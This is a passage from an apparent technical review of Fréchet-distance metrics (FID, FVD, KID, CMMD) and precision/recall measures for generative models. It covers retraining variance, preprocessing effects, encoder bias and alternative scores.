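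Error bars in papers often leave out the variation from retraining a model. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) redraws 49,000 generated and 49,000 training images ten times and gets narrow intervals. These suit a study of how FID changes with guidance strength, but they don't cover retraining. *Shiva-DiT* (2026), on speeding up an image generator, produces new images with five seeds and finds standard deviations from 0.07 to 0.27. It uses the same prompts and seeds for every version and compares the versions pair by pair, which is a good way to reduce sampling noise. One fast version beat the original on all five seeds, by 0.74 to 1.36 points, but this comparison doesn't cover retraining either.

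*NoiseRater* (2026) repeats the training and reports a standard deviation of at most 0.13 on scores of around 60. But all its runs continue from the same network, which had already trained for 400,000 steps, so runs from scratch would probably vary more.

Tuning the guidance strength somewhat reduces the variation between networks. Dufour and colleagues searched for the strength with the lowest FID for each network and each set of starting noise, and each search took about 14 evaluations. The average FID fell to 7.42, with a standard deviation of 0.050 between networks and 0.027 within a single network. The spread between networks as a percentage of the average score (the *coefficient of variation*) fell from 1.26% to 0.67%. By the same calculation as before, the difference in FID between two single runs would now have a standard deviation of 0.08.

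Tuning also changed how the networks ranked. The correlation between their ranks with and without guidance was 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order, and 8 of the 25 moved by at least five places. Anyone choosing among several networks should therefore compare them with the guidance they intend to use.

### How far the 1.3% carries over

Within the SiT family, the coefficient of variation of FID is fairly stable. Dufour and colleagues measured it for four model sizes at 19 points in training, from 200,000 to 2 million steps. Without guidance, it ranged from 0.74% to 2.06%, with a median of 1.30%. Larger models did not vary less. At the end of training, the smallest model had the lowest value, 0.74%, and the largest had 1.42%. Chance differences between copies of the same model can also look like faster training. The best copy of the largest model needed 1 million steps to reach the FID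 that the worst reached after 2 million.

From the median they derive a rule for the 95% margin of error around an average over n training runs:

margin = ± 0.0254 × FID / √n

At an FID of 15, a single run has a margin of ±0.38. Dufour and colleagues say that reducing this to below ±0.1 takes 25 runs, but by their formula, 15 runs are enough.

They are less consistent about how large a gap between two methods has to be to be conclusive. In different places they call gaps inconclusive below 1.3%, below 2% and below 3 to 4%. Only the 3 to 4% threshold is strict enough for comparing two single runs. The 0.65 worked out above is 1.9% of the average score, so two runs of the same recipe would differ by 2% or more over a quarter of the time, but by more than 3.7% only about one time in twenty.

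There is little evidence outside this family. Dufour and colleagues used one training objective, one dataset and one resolution, and they describe the 1.3% as a target for calibrating that combination. Tuned guidance halves it, and replacing Inception-v3 with the encoder DINOv2 lowers it to 0.86%. GANs may vary more. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) trained the GAN StyleGAN2 three times on each of four versions of a face dataset and reported a spread of 2% to 4% of the score in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*. Sampling noise also varies, from 0.4% to about 1% of the FID in Chong and Forsyth's 50 repeats per model. For a new kind of model, 1.3% is a reasonable first guess at the order of magnitude, but a few training runs would be much better evidence.

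### Resizing and compression

Parmar and colleagues mainly studied how images are processed before they reach the encoder. Inception-v3 takes images 299 pixels square, so the software has to resize everything first. To shrink an image properly, it must blur the image slightly, and more so for larger reductions. Otherwise fine detail such as hair turns into jagged false patterns, an effect called *aliasing*. Unlike the image library PIL, the common FID programs for TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used machine-learning libraries, didn't adjust the blur to the size of the reduction.

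The table shows the effect on FFHQ, a set of face photographs 1,024 pixels square. Bicubic and bilinear are two ways of averaging neighbouring pixels. The first column of scores compares the photographs with the same photographs resized by PIL's bicubic method, so every value should be 0. The other two columns give scores for faces from StyleGAN2.

| Resizing method | Same real photographs | Generated faces, real ones resized by PIL bicubic | Generated faces, real ones resized the same way |
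| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| No blur at all | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

A lab can easily end up in the middle column if it downloads a reference mean and covariance from another group, then processes its own images with a different program than that group used. This mismatch more than doubles the FID of an unchanged generator.

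When both sets of images go through the same program, the differences are much smaller, but the worst resizing gives the best score. Parmar and colleagues take this to mean that proper resizing makes FID more sensitive to differences between real and generated faces, so the lower score comes from a less sensitive measurement. They also found that the choice of resizing could change which model, or which stage of training, scored best.

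Resizing images before training also affects the score. Parmar and colleagues shrank FFHQ to 256 pixels by four methods and trained StyleGAN2 on each version. The networks trained on properly resized photographs had an average FID of 6.21, while those trained on photographs shrunk without blur averaged 4.82. Each network had a different set of photographs to imitate, and the properly resized ones may have been harder.

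File formats can have an even larger effect. JPEG saves space by discarding detail that people barely notice, while PNG keeps every pixel. Parmar and colleagues saved FFHQ photographs at 256 pixels as JPEGs at quality 75, PIL's default, and compared them with PNG copies of the same photographs. The FID was about 21, although people can hardly tell the two apart. StyleGAN2 scores about 3 on this dataset. By FID, then, its invented faces are closer to the real photographs than those same photographs are after an ordinary save. (Not every detail matters this much. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers changed FID by less than 0.01.)

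Compression can also improve a score. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on LSUN church photographs that were already JPEGs at quality 75. The generated images scored 4.00 when saved as PNGs and 3.48 when compressed as JPEGs at quality 87. The score improved by 13%, although the generator was the same and the images looked no better. The compressed images match the reference set more closely because they share some of its compression artifacts.

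With generators that take a category as input, the researcher must also choose the categories. Some researchers draw one at random for each of the 50,000 images, and others request exactly 50 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. *AlphaFlow* (2025) finds that the balanced choice lowers FID by up to 10%. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) reports an advantage of about 0.1 points and notes that many earlier papers don't give such details. The finite-sample excess probably explains part of the difference, because random draws might give one category 40 images and another 60, and balancing removes that variation. But this doesn't obviously explain why Fréchet distances with other encoders barely changed in *AlphaFlow*.

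### What a reported FID has to state

A difference in any of these choices can be larger than the improvement a paper reports. For a reader to compare an FID with another one, the paper has to state:

- how many images the researchers generated, and whether they extrapolated the score;
- which real images form the reference set, and where its mean and covariance come from;
- which program and version computed the score, how it resized the images, and which file format each set had;
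- how the researchers chose the categories or prompts;
- the number of sampling steps and the strength of guidance, including how finely they tuned it (Dufour and colleagues estimate that an error of 0.05 in the guidance strength adds about as much noise as drawing new images);
- how many times they trained the model, how many sets of images they drew from each network, and which of the two the error bar covers.

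Most of these details can be reported in a sentence or two. Parmar and colleagues released a program, clean-fid, that standardizes the resizing and supplies precomputed reference statistics, so naming the program specifies several of these details.

Repeating the training is the expensive part of measuring how much a score varies. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) reports no error bars because they are "too expensive" and "highly uncommon for our community". The expense is real, since the experiments by Dufour and colleagues took about 100,000 hours on high-end graphics cards, but other labs' omission of error bars is a poor reason to leave them out. A lab that can afford only one training run can still say so, score several sets of images from that run, and treat a lead of less than about 4% over another single run as undecided.

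## How the choice of encoder changes the score

Two labs that use the same images, sample size and resizing program can still rank two generators differently if they use different encoders. Stein and colleagues compared StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, with the diffusion model DiT-XL/2, both trained on ImageNet. Their FIDs, computed with Inception-v3, were almost equal at 2.91 and 2.80, but with DINOv2 as the encoder the Fréchet distances were 215 and 79. Each encoder has its own scale, so distances can only be compared within one encoder. People who tried to tell each generator's images from real photographs were wrong 15% of the time with StyleGAN-XL and 29% of the time with DiT. Only the DINOv2 distance reflects that DiT's images were clearly harder to spot.

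The formula is the same for both encoders, but the distance between two images in feature space depends on the task each encoder learned. A difference between images that didn't help with that task may be missing from the features, in which case it can't affect the score, even if it is obvious to a person.

### The influence of ImageNet's classes

The 2,048 Inception-v3 features used for FID are only one step away from the network's prediction of the ImageNet class. The network multiplies them by a table of weights and adds constants to get a score for each class. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) investigates how this affects FID.

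"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" first mapped which parts of an image affect FID most. Because FID is computed over a set of images, the study took the mean and covariance of 49,999 generated images, added one more image, and calculated how strongly each of its regions influenced FID. For the face photographs of FFHQ, the most influential regions were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so the network's top prediction for a portrait is something like "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard", and the influential region was wherever that object would be. The maps for cat pictures made more sense, since ImageNet has several classes of cat.

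If FID depends so much on these incidental classes, it should be possible to lower it just by getting the classes right. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this with StyleGAN2:

1. Classify 50,000 real photographs with Inception-v3 and count how many fall into each class.
2. Generate images and classify them in the same way.
3. Keep each generated image unless its class already has as many images as in the real set.
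4. Compute FID on the 50,000 images kept.

Selecting among the generator's images, without changing the generator, lowered FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets. To check whether the selected images were better, the researchers rescored them with other encoders. The distance fell by 3% to 11% with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, but by at most 2% with CLIP, which learned from captions rather than ImageNet classes.

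A 10% change in FID is hard to see by eye, so they looked for a larger change. They generated 250,000 images and adjusted a weight for each to make FID as low as possible. They then drew 50,000 images using the weights as probabilities.

| Dataset | FID, ordinary sample | FID, selected sample | Change in FID | Change in the CLIP distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FFHQ (faces) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
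| LSUN Cat | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| LSUN Car | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| LSUN Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| AFHQ-v2 Dog | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

The images with the largest weights had visible faults about as often as those with the smallest, whereas a real improvement of 60% would be a major advance and easy to see. The CLIP distance fell a little, so the selected images may be slightly better, but by much less than the change in FID would imply.

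This larger drop comes from matching all the features, so it doesn't by itself show that classes are responsible. The researchers showed this in a further experiment, where they reduced each image to a list of its N most likely classes and matched only those lists. Even for small N, FID fell steeply, while the CLIP distance hardly moved.

A generator can get the same advantage by accident, without anyone selecting its images. In some GANs, the discriminator, which the generator is trained to fool, is also built on an ImageNet classifier. One of them, Projected FastGAN, reached about the same FID on faces as StyleGAN2, although its faces were visibly more distorted. Its CLIP distance was much worse than StyleGAN2's, consistent with how the faces looked. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think that using the classifier in training led the generator to reproduce the ImageNet-like details of the photographs.

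They still consider FID dependable for following a single training run and generally trustworthy for comparing small changes to one method. It is less reliable for comparing two quite different methods, as leaderboards do.

### People against nine encoders

A year later, Stein and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale. They collected 41 generators trained on four datasets and had at least 25 people judge each generator. Each participant did 40 practice trials and then 200 scored ones, half with real photographs and half with generated images, and was told the right answer after every response. The *human error rate* is the share of the 200 scored trials that a participant got wrong. A higher rate is better for the generator, and at 50% people are only guessing.

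People misjudged images from diffusion models most often on three of the datasets, and on faces they misjudged diffusion and GAN images equally often. GANs often had better FIDs anyway. Among the bedroom generators, a GAN had the best FID, 1.79, and people misjudged its images 15% of the time. ADM, a diffusion model, had a worse FID of 2.20, but people misjudged its images 39% of the time.

The researchers then computed Fréchet distances with nine encoders. Some, including Inception-v3, had learned from class labels. Most of the others were *self-supervised*, meaning they learned from a task that needs no labels, such as filling in a hidden part of the picture. The researchers also repeated the previous study's heatmaps for eight of the encoders, which show how differently the encoders respond to the same image.

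| Encoder | Training task | Regions that most affect the distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | Name the ImageNet class | A single object, usually the predicted class |
| ConvNeXt | Name the class, from a larger version of ImageNet | Much the same |
| CLIP | Match images with their captions | A few main objects, such as eyes, lips or a bed |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | Textures and shapes across the whole image |
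| DINOv2 | Give matching features to two views of one image | Main objects and the overall structure |

ConvNeXt is newer and larger than Inception-v3 and learned many more classes, but the two networks produce similar heatmaps. This suggests that the problem comes from training on class labels rather than from the network's age.

Stein and colleagues state that no existing metric correlates strongly with human evaluation. This holds for scores computed from Inception features on the three larger datasets, but not for the tiny images of CIFAR-10, and not for every encoder. Their results for individual generators give the following rank correlations between low Fréchet distance and high human error rate, where 1 means both measures rank the generators in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

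| Dataset | Generators | With Inception-v3 | With DINOv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 11 | −0.15 | 0.84 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 8 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| FFHQ (faces) | 9 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

DINOv2 matches human judgments far better than Inception-v3 on ImageNet and bedrooms, but no better on faces. People ranked StyleGAN2-ADA third of the nine face generators, while the DINOv2 distance ranked it eighth. Nine generators are too few to conclude much, but the paper recommends replacing Inception-v3 entirely, and its evidence for that comes mostly from the other two datasets.

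The choice of DINOv2 over the other self-supervised encoders is also partly a matter of taste. MAE and the large version of CLIP also matched human judgement far better than Inception-v3, but Stein and colleagues prefer DINOv2 because its heatmaps cover both the important objects and the picture as a whole. Self-supervision alone is not enough, since SwAV, which earlier researchers had proposed as a replacement for Inception-v3, did relatively poorly. Versions of the same encoder can also differ. The smaller CLIP-B/32, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used as their check, tracked human judgement much less well than the larger version.

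#### Is FID unfair to diffusion models?

The human error rate measures only realism, while FID also depends on variety. If diffusion models made realistic but repetitive images, their worse FIDs would be justified. Stein and colleagues checked this by measuring variety within each ImageNet class. GigaGAN matched the variety of real photographs less closely than most diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID than most of them. Stein and colleagues also found no sign that people were mistaking rare but real pictures for fakes. They found no conclusive evidence of exact copies of training images on the three larger datasets. But a few images from the generators with the best DINOv2 distances on ImageNet and bedrooms closely resembled particular training photographs (fewer than 0.5% of DiT's images did).

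They conclude that Inception-v3 unfairly underrates diffusion models. Part of the effect may instead come from overrating certain GANs. StyleGAN-XL and the two bedroom GANs with the lowest FIDs were all trained against an ImageNet classifier, as was Projected FastGAN. That can't be the whole explanation, because BigGAN was not trained this way and still had a better (lower) FID than the diffusion model ADM, 7.9 compared with 11.8, although people misjudged its images only 16% of the time, compared with 27% for ADM.

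The choice of encoder also affects how much variety counts toward the score. Stein and colleagues included a version of DiT with much stronger guidance, whose images were more realistic but less varied. Its error rate rose from 29% to 33%, the highest on ImageNet. Its FID rose from 2.80 to 17.24, about six times as high, while its DINOv2 distance rose only from 79 to 99. Which distance treats the lost variety correctly depends on what the images are for. The loss matters little for producing one convincing picture but may matter a lot for producing 50,000 training images.

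#### What later work has added

Both studies tested generators that are now outdated. All 41 models in the second study date from 2023 or earlier, and each was trained on a single dataset, so the correlations above may not hold for current text-to-image systems. The encoder problem remains, and researchers have since proposed averaging the distance over six encoders so that the score doesn't depend on any one of them.

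A new encoder doesn't remove the dependence on the reference set either. Lee and Kim repeated their analysis of Stable Diffusion 1.5 against COCO with DINOv2 features. The direction that contributed most to the distance again ran from cluttered scenes to simple compositions. It accounted for 14% of the distance, compared with 24% for Inception-v3, but the average real and generated images were further apart along it, at 2.2 standard deviations compared with 0.69. The generated images are in fact simpler than COCO's photographs, and a better encoder also detects the difference.

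### Video scores and flicker

The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies the same formula to videos. Its usual encoder is I3D, a network trained to classify human actions in Kinetics-400, a collection of labelled clips. The network often doesn't need to be sensitive to motion to do this. For example, a saxophone appears only in the class "playing saxophone", so the network can identify the action from a single frame.

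In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by damaging real videos in two ways. They warped or blurred every frame of a clip identically in one version. In the other, they applied a new distortion of the same strength to each frame, so the clip also flickered. Ordinary FID on the separate frames differed by about 1% or less between the two versions, which confirms that the frames were equally bad. Any difference in FVD must therefore come from the flicker.

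The flicker raised FVD by 3.6% on a dataset of faces, by 14% to 18% on four other datasets, and by 35.7% on time-lapse videos of the sky. There is no standard for how much flicker should raise FVD, so whether these increases are small depends on what one expects. Ge and colleagues compare them with results from VideoMAE-v2, an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of unlabelled videos. With one version of it, the increase from flickering warps was five times as large as with I3D.

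In their second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they replaced every generated video with its first frame repeated 16 times, so that nothing moved. They then selected 2,048 of 16,384 frozen videos to make FVD as low as possible, using much the same weighting method as in the image experiments. The table shows the results for one generator, a GAN called DIGAN.

| Videos | Encoder | As generated | Frozen | Frozen and selected |
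| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skies | I3D | 157 | 231 | 116 |
| Skies | VideoMAE-v2 | 175 | 408 | 363 |
| Human actions | I3D | 562 | 1,303 | 716 |
| Human actions | VideoMAE-v2 | 378 | 952 | 860 |

With I3D, the selected frozen videos of the sky scored better than the generator's moving ones. Skies suit this trick because they change slowly. For human actions, freezing the videos more than doubled FVD, and selection reversed only part of the increase. I3D features therefore carry some information about motion, but good individual frames can make up for a surprising amount of missing motion. Across the generators tested, selection lowered the FVD of frozen videos by 32% to 55% with I3D, but by only 5% to 13% with VideoMAE-v2.

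The bias has also led to wrong rankings of real generators. StyleGAN-V normally makes natural-looking videos of skies, but one variant falls into a visibly repeating pattern in long clips. Over 128 frames, the faulty version got a better (lower) score than the normal one with I3D, 173 against 191. With VideoMAE-v2, the faulty version scored worse, 617 against 333.

#### Why VideoMAE-v2 is more sensitive

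VideoMAE-v2 differs from I3D in size, design, training data and training task, so any of these could explain the result. Ge and colleagues therefore compared two networks of similar size, both trained on Kinetics-400, one to name actions and the other to reconstruct hidden parts of the video. The difference between these two accounted for most of the gain in sensitivity, which suggests that the training task was the main cause. The training data also matter. Further training on Something-Something-v2, whose clips look alike and differ mainly in how things move, made VideoMAE-v2 at least three times as sensitive to flicker as further training on Kinetics did.

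Lee and Kim looked at where the flicker goes in feature space. They rebuilt the two damaged sets from 2,048 clips and used their decomposition of the Fréchet distance to find two groups of ten directions. Going from real videos to steadily distorted ones gives the "appearance" directions, and going from steadily distorted videos to flickering ones gives the "flicker" directions. They then measured how much of the distance between real and flickering videos lies along each group. For motion blur, the I3D figures were 66% along appearance and 27% along flicker. For VideoMAE-v2 they were 18% and 61%. (The groups overlap, so the shares needn't add up to 100%.)

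Flickering videos therefore do get worse I3D scores, but mostly because of blur that steady videos have too. Flicker added 41% to the score at the mildest blur but only 7% at the harshest, where the blur itself accounted for nearly all of the score.

The contrast is weaker for a real generator, the text-to-video model ModelScope. With I3D, 29% of ModelScope's distance from real video lay along the blur-based appearance directions and 15% along the flicker directions. With VideoMAE-v2, the two shares were equal, at just under 10% each. Most of the distance therefore comes from something other than these two kinds of damage.

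#### What researchers use now

I3D is still in use. *SCOPE* (2026), which tests simulated worlds for shooting games, reports standard FVD but adds a similarity score from V-JEPA, a video encoder trained to predict hidden parts of clips. *WorldArena* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict what a robot will see, replaces FVD with a different distance, computed on V-JEPA features. *Beyond FVD* (2024) had already tested the same combination and found that it came closer to human judgements than standard FVD. However, the people in that study judged artificially distorted videos, so the result is weaker evidence about the faults that generators actually produce.

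A more radical option is to give the encoder no appearance information at all. *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (2025) tracks individual points through a video and gives the encoder only their tracks. Colour and texture can then affect the score only by disrupting the tracking. This score complements FVD well but is a poor replacement for it, because a video with realistic motion can still look bad.

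### Sound, molecules, proteins and plasma

The Fréchet Audio Distance dates from 2018, when its inventors used it to evaluate programs that clean up music recordings. Its original encoder, VGGish, was trained to label the soundtracks of online videos. That training can teach an encoder to distinguish a violin from a barking dog, but it doesn't guarantee that the score will separate a good violin performance from a bad one, which evaluating a music generator may require.

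Generated molecules are usually scored with the Fréchet ChemNet Distance. ChemNet was trained to predict how molecules behave in biological tests, so the distance compares them with a reference set by features that matter for drug activity. Like FID, it scores the set as a whole, and a low value doesn't mean that any particular molecule works or can be synthesized.

Protein FID shows how easily even experts can misread such a score. Proteins fold into regular pieces, mainly spirals called alpha helices and flat structures called beta sheets, joined by irregular stretches called coil. The most common test of a generated protein is *designability*. One program proposes a chain of amino acids for the generated shape, a second predicts how that chain would fold, and the protein passes if the prediction is within 2 ångströms of the generated shape. Helices are easier to get right than sheets because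 they depend on bonds between nearby parts of the chain. A generator can therefore pass the test consistently by making almost only helices.

Faltings and colleagues introduced Protein FID in 2025. It encodes generated and real protein structures with the encoder of ESM3, a large protein model, reduces each structure's features to 32 numbers, and computes the Fréchet distance between the two sets. They attributed part of the gap between generated and real proteins to missing beta sheets.

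Lee and Kim checked this with 467 structures from the generator La-Proteina. Although 58% of the structures had no sheets, the direction that separates helix-rich from sheet-rich proteins accounted for only 5.5% of Protein FID. Another direction, which Lee and Kim call structural regularity, accounted for 66% and corresponds mainly to a lack of coil. The generated proteins are too regular, and this raises Protein FID far more than the lack of sheets does. Correcting only the balance between helices and sheets would therefore barely improve the score.

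The percentages understate how much the two explanations overlap. Lee and Kim's combination of structural properties has a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the main direction, which leaves a good deal unexplained, and the direction also leans somewhat towards helices. A protein made almost entirely of helices contains little coil, so some of the 66% may be due to the original problem.

Some fields have no ready-made classifier. Galletti, Gutenbrunner and colleagues (2026), in *A Shortcut to Statistically Steady-State Turbulence with Flow Matching*, generate snapshots of turbulent plasma, the hot charged gas in a fusion reactor. Each snapshot is a five-dimensional grid, which an image encoder can't take as input. As their encoder, they use a frozen copy of GyroSwin, a network trained to predict how such plasma changes over time and how much heat it carries outwards. Since different layers of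 GyroSwin represent different physical quantities, they report a separate Fréchet distance for each of three layers.

Plasma has a great advantage over pictures because the score can be checked against physical quantities. Galletti and colleagues report that a lower distance went with more accurate predictions of heat flow, and with a faster start for a conventional simulation initialized from the generated snapshot. A possible weakness is that their generator compresses its data with the same kind of network layers that GyroSwin uses. The GANs trained against ImageNet classifiers are a reason to be careful when a generator and its evaluator have much in common, though the physical checks offer some protection here.

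### Retinal images as training data

There is only poor evidence that an encoder trained on medical images gives a better score for medical images. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, cite a 2024 study by Woodland and colleagues in which an encoder trained on radiology images matched human judgements of realism less well than one trained on ImageNet. In their own experiments, Wu, Liu and colleagues instead test whether the score predicts how useful generated images are for training another model.

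The main experiment used photographs of the back of the eye. Only 2,616 photographs in the training set show signs of glaucoma that call for referral, and 78,537 do not, so a classifier trained on this set tends to miss the disease. Wu and colleagues generated 75,921 additional glaucoma images to make the two groups equal, trained two classifiers on the mixture, and tested them on real photographs. They did this with ten versions of the GAN StyleGAN3, saved at successive points in training, and with seven settings of a diffusion model. In a second experiment, they used seven settings of another diffusion model to generate cross-sectional retinal scans, then used the scans to train programs that outline the retina's layers.

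They computed seven scores for every version, including Fréchet distances with Inception-v3, CLIP and RETFound, an encoder trained on retinal images. They compared each score's ranking with the usefulness ranking by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The ideal value is −1 because a low distance is supposed to go with a good classifier.

For StyleGAN3, τ was +0.69 with Inception-v3, CLIP and four of the other scores, and +0.64 with RETFound. A value of 0.69 means that in about 38 of the 45 pairs of versions, the one with the better FID gave the worse classifier. FID improved from 176 to 17 over these ten versions, while the images became less useful as training data. For the two diffusion models, τ was between −0.05 and −0.43, which is the right direction but too weak to be statistically significant.

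The StyleGAN3 result comes from ten stages of a single training run, not ten independent generators, so anything that changed steadily during that run, such as a gradual loss of variety, would produce the same pattern. Wu and colleagues mention reduced variety, too few difficult cases and wrong labels as possible causes, without settling on one. The classifiers also saw 29 generated glaucoma images for every real one, so defects in the generated images had an unusually large effect. The diffusion results are weak evidence in either direction because each rests on seven settings, and in the glaucoma experiment the last three had nearly the same FID, between 67.8 and 68.9, so their order is mostly chance.

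The experiment shows more firmly that changing the encoder made little difference. The seven scores mostly ranked the generators alike, with τ above 0.7 for 78% of the pairs of scores, even though their encoders were trained on ImageNet classes, captions, unlabelled photographs and retinal images. All seven measure how closely the generated images resemble real ones. A classifier that misses glaucoma may need something other than close resemblance, such as more of the unusual cases that are left out when images closely match the average. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a generator mainly by training the classifier and testing it on real patients' images, and suggest partial training runs as one way to reduce the computation required.

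## Other ways to compare generated and real data

Even with a better encoder, the Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, and it merges realism and variety into one number. Researchers can fix these faults by keeping the encoder and changing how the features are compared. *TRIG* (2026), a paper on texture in generated images, notes that most studies of the reliability of such scores examine the Inception features rather than the comparison.

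### Kernel distances and KID

A *kernel* is a formula that takes the features of two images and gives a number for how similar they are. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares two sets of images using three averages of that number:

MMD² = (average similarity of two generated images) + (average similarity of two real images) − 2 × (average similarity of a generated and a real image)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and cancel out. The result is positive if the generated images cluster separately, because they then resemble one another more than they resemble the real images.

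Bińkowski and colleagues used this to define the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). It keeps the Inception features and uses a cubic kernel,

k(x, y) = ( x·y / d + 1 )³

where x·y is the sum of the products of corresponding features and d is the number of features, 2,048.

KID removes FID's sample bias. Its estimate is right on average at any sample size, as long as the averages leave out each image's similarity to itself. Bińkowski and colleagues compared CIFAR-10's training images with its test images, which should score about 0. KID was essentially 0 with 2,000 images, while FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000. An estimate that is right on average must sometimes fall below a true value of 0, so slightly negative KIDs are normal, as *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) points out.

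With a single feature, multiplying out the cube gives

KID = 3 (difference in the average of x)² + 3 (difference in the average of x²)² + (difference in the average of x³)²

With 2,048 features, KID likewise compares the averages of products of up to three features. It therefore responds to skewness, which FID ignores, but it is zero whenever all these averages match. For example, the fair coin that pays +1 or −1 has averages of 0, 1 and 0 for x, x² and x³, the same as the standard normal, so both the KID and the FD between them are 0. The averages of x⁴ differ (1 for the coin, 3 for the normal), but a cubic kernel doesn't compare them.

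The same thing happens with real features. Chen compared 2,500 real images with artificial two-humped features that had the same mean and covariance, and got a KID of −0.0003. Comparing real images with other real images gave 0.0001.

### CMMD

A Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), doesn't have this limitation. Its series expansion contains products of every order, so the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the coin and the standard normal, with σ = 1, MMD² is about 0.04.

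In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) combine this kernel with features from a large version of CLIP. They set σ to 10, multiply the result by 1,000 to make it readable, and call the metric CMMD. CMMD changes both the encoder and the comparison, which makes it harder to tell which change is responsible for the results.

One test used Muse, a text-to-image model that refines each image over several steps. One version ran all 32 steps and the other stopped after 23. Three people judged each of 1,633 pairs of images, made from the same prompt and random seed, and chose the better-looking image.

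| | All steps | Stopped early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of pairs won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Lower is better for all three scores, so FID and KID both rank the version that people rejected as better. In a second test, Jayasumana and colleagues converted Muse's images into the codes of an image compressor, replaced each code with a random one with probability 0.2, and rebuilt the images. The damage is clearly visible, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190.

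The human study covers only two settings of one model. Its reference set was COCO, for which extra sampling steps also worsened Stable Diffusion's FID. The raters judged images made from different prompts from those used for the scores. However, a 92.5% preference is hard to attribute to these limitations alone.

CMMD's advantage probably comes more from CLIP than from the kernel. KID also uses a kernel, and it was wrong in the same direction as FID. CMMD's settings also suggest this. In the paper's supplement, Jayasumana and colleagues note that their CLIP features all have length 1, so the features of two images are never more than 2 apart. With σ = 10, the kernel stays between 0.98 and 1, and over that range it is almost linear in x·y. A linear kernel compares only the means. Expanding the kernel as a series shows that all other differences can add at most about 0.1 to a CMMD. So although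 CMMD can in theory detect any difference between two distributions, in practice it is close to the squared distance between two average CLIP features. The human study doesn't include a Fréchet distance on CLIP features, which would have been a useful control.

CMMD also depends on what CLIP learned. *M3-Score* (2026), which proposes scores for generated radiology images, argues that CLIP lacks the knowledge to evaluate anatomy and disease because it was trained on natural images.

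### Precision and recall

Kernel distances still give one number for opposite faults. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, show four versions of the face generator StyleGAN. Two had almost the same FID, although one made good faces with limited variety and nearly all the faces from the other were of low quality. Their alternative gives two numbers:

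1. Pass equal numbers of real and generated images through a frozen encoder. They use 50,000 of each and VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier.
2. Draw a ball around each real image's features, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour (they use k = 3).
3. *Precision* is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls.
4. Draw balls around the generated images in the same way. *Recall* is the share of real images that fall inside at least one of those.

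The weak point is that an isolated image gets an enormous ball. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, therefore propose two replacements that use only the balls around real images:

density = (number of times a generated image falls inside a real ball) / (k × number of generated images)

coverage = (number of real balls with at least one generated image inside) / (number of real images)

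Suppose each image has only one feature and k = 2. The real images have values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, where 10 is an outlier. The generated images have values 0.5, 6, 7, 13 and 14, so only one is near the main group of real images.

| Real image | Distance to second-nearest real image | Ball | Generated images inside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | −2 to 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | none |
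| 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 | none |
| 10 | 8 | 2 to 18 | 6, 7, 13, 14 |

Precision is 100% because every generated image is inside a real image's ball, though four of the five are only inside the outlier's. Recall is also 100%, because the generated images are so far apart that their balls are large. The ball around 0.5 stretches from −6 to 7 and contains the whole main group of real images, and the ball around 6 contains the outlier.

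For density, the image at 0.5 is in two balls and the other four are in one each, for a total of 6. Dividing by 2 × 5 gives 60%. Coverage is 3 balls out of 5, also 60%. Both scores describe this poor set better than 100% does, though they are still too high.

Naeem and colleagues found the same effect in real generators. When they added the most unusual 10% or so of StyleGAN's images to the rest, recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%. For a perfect generator, density averages 1 and coverage averages about 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.97 for k = 5, whatever the data. Precision and recall have no such formula. For two samples from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution, precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.67.

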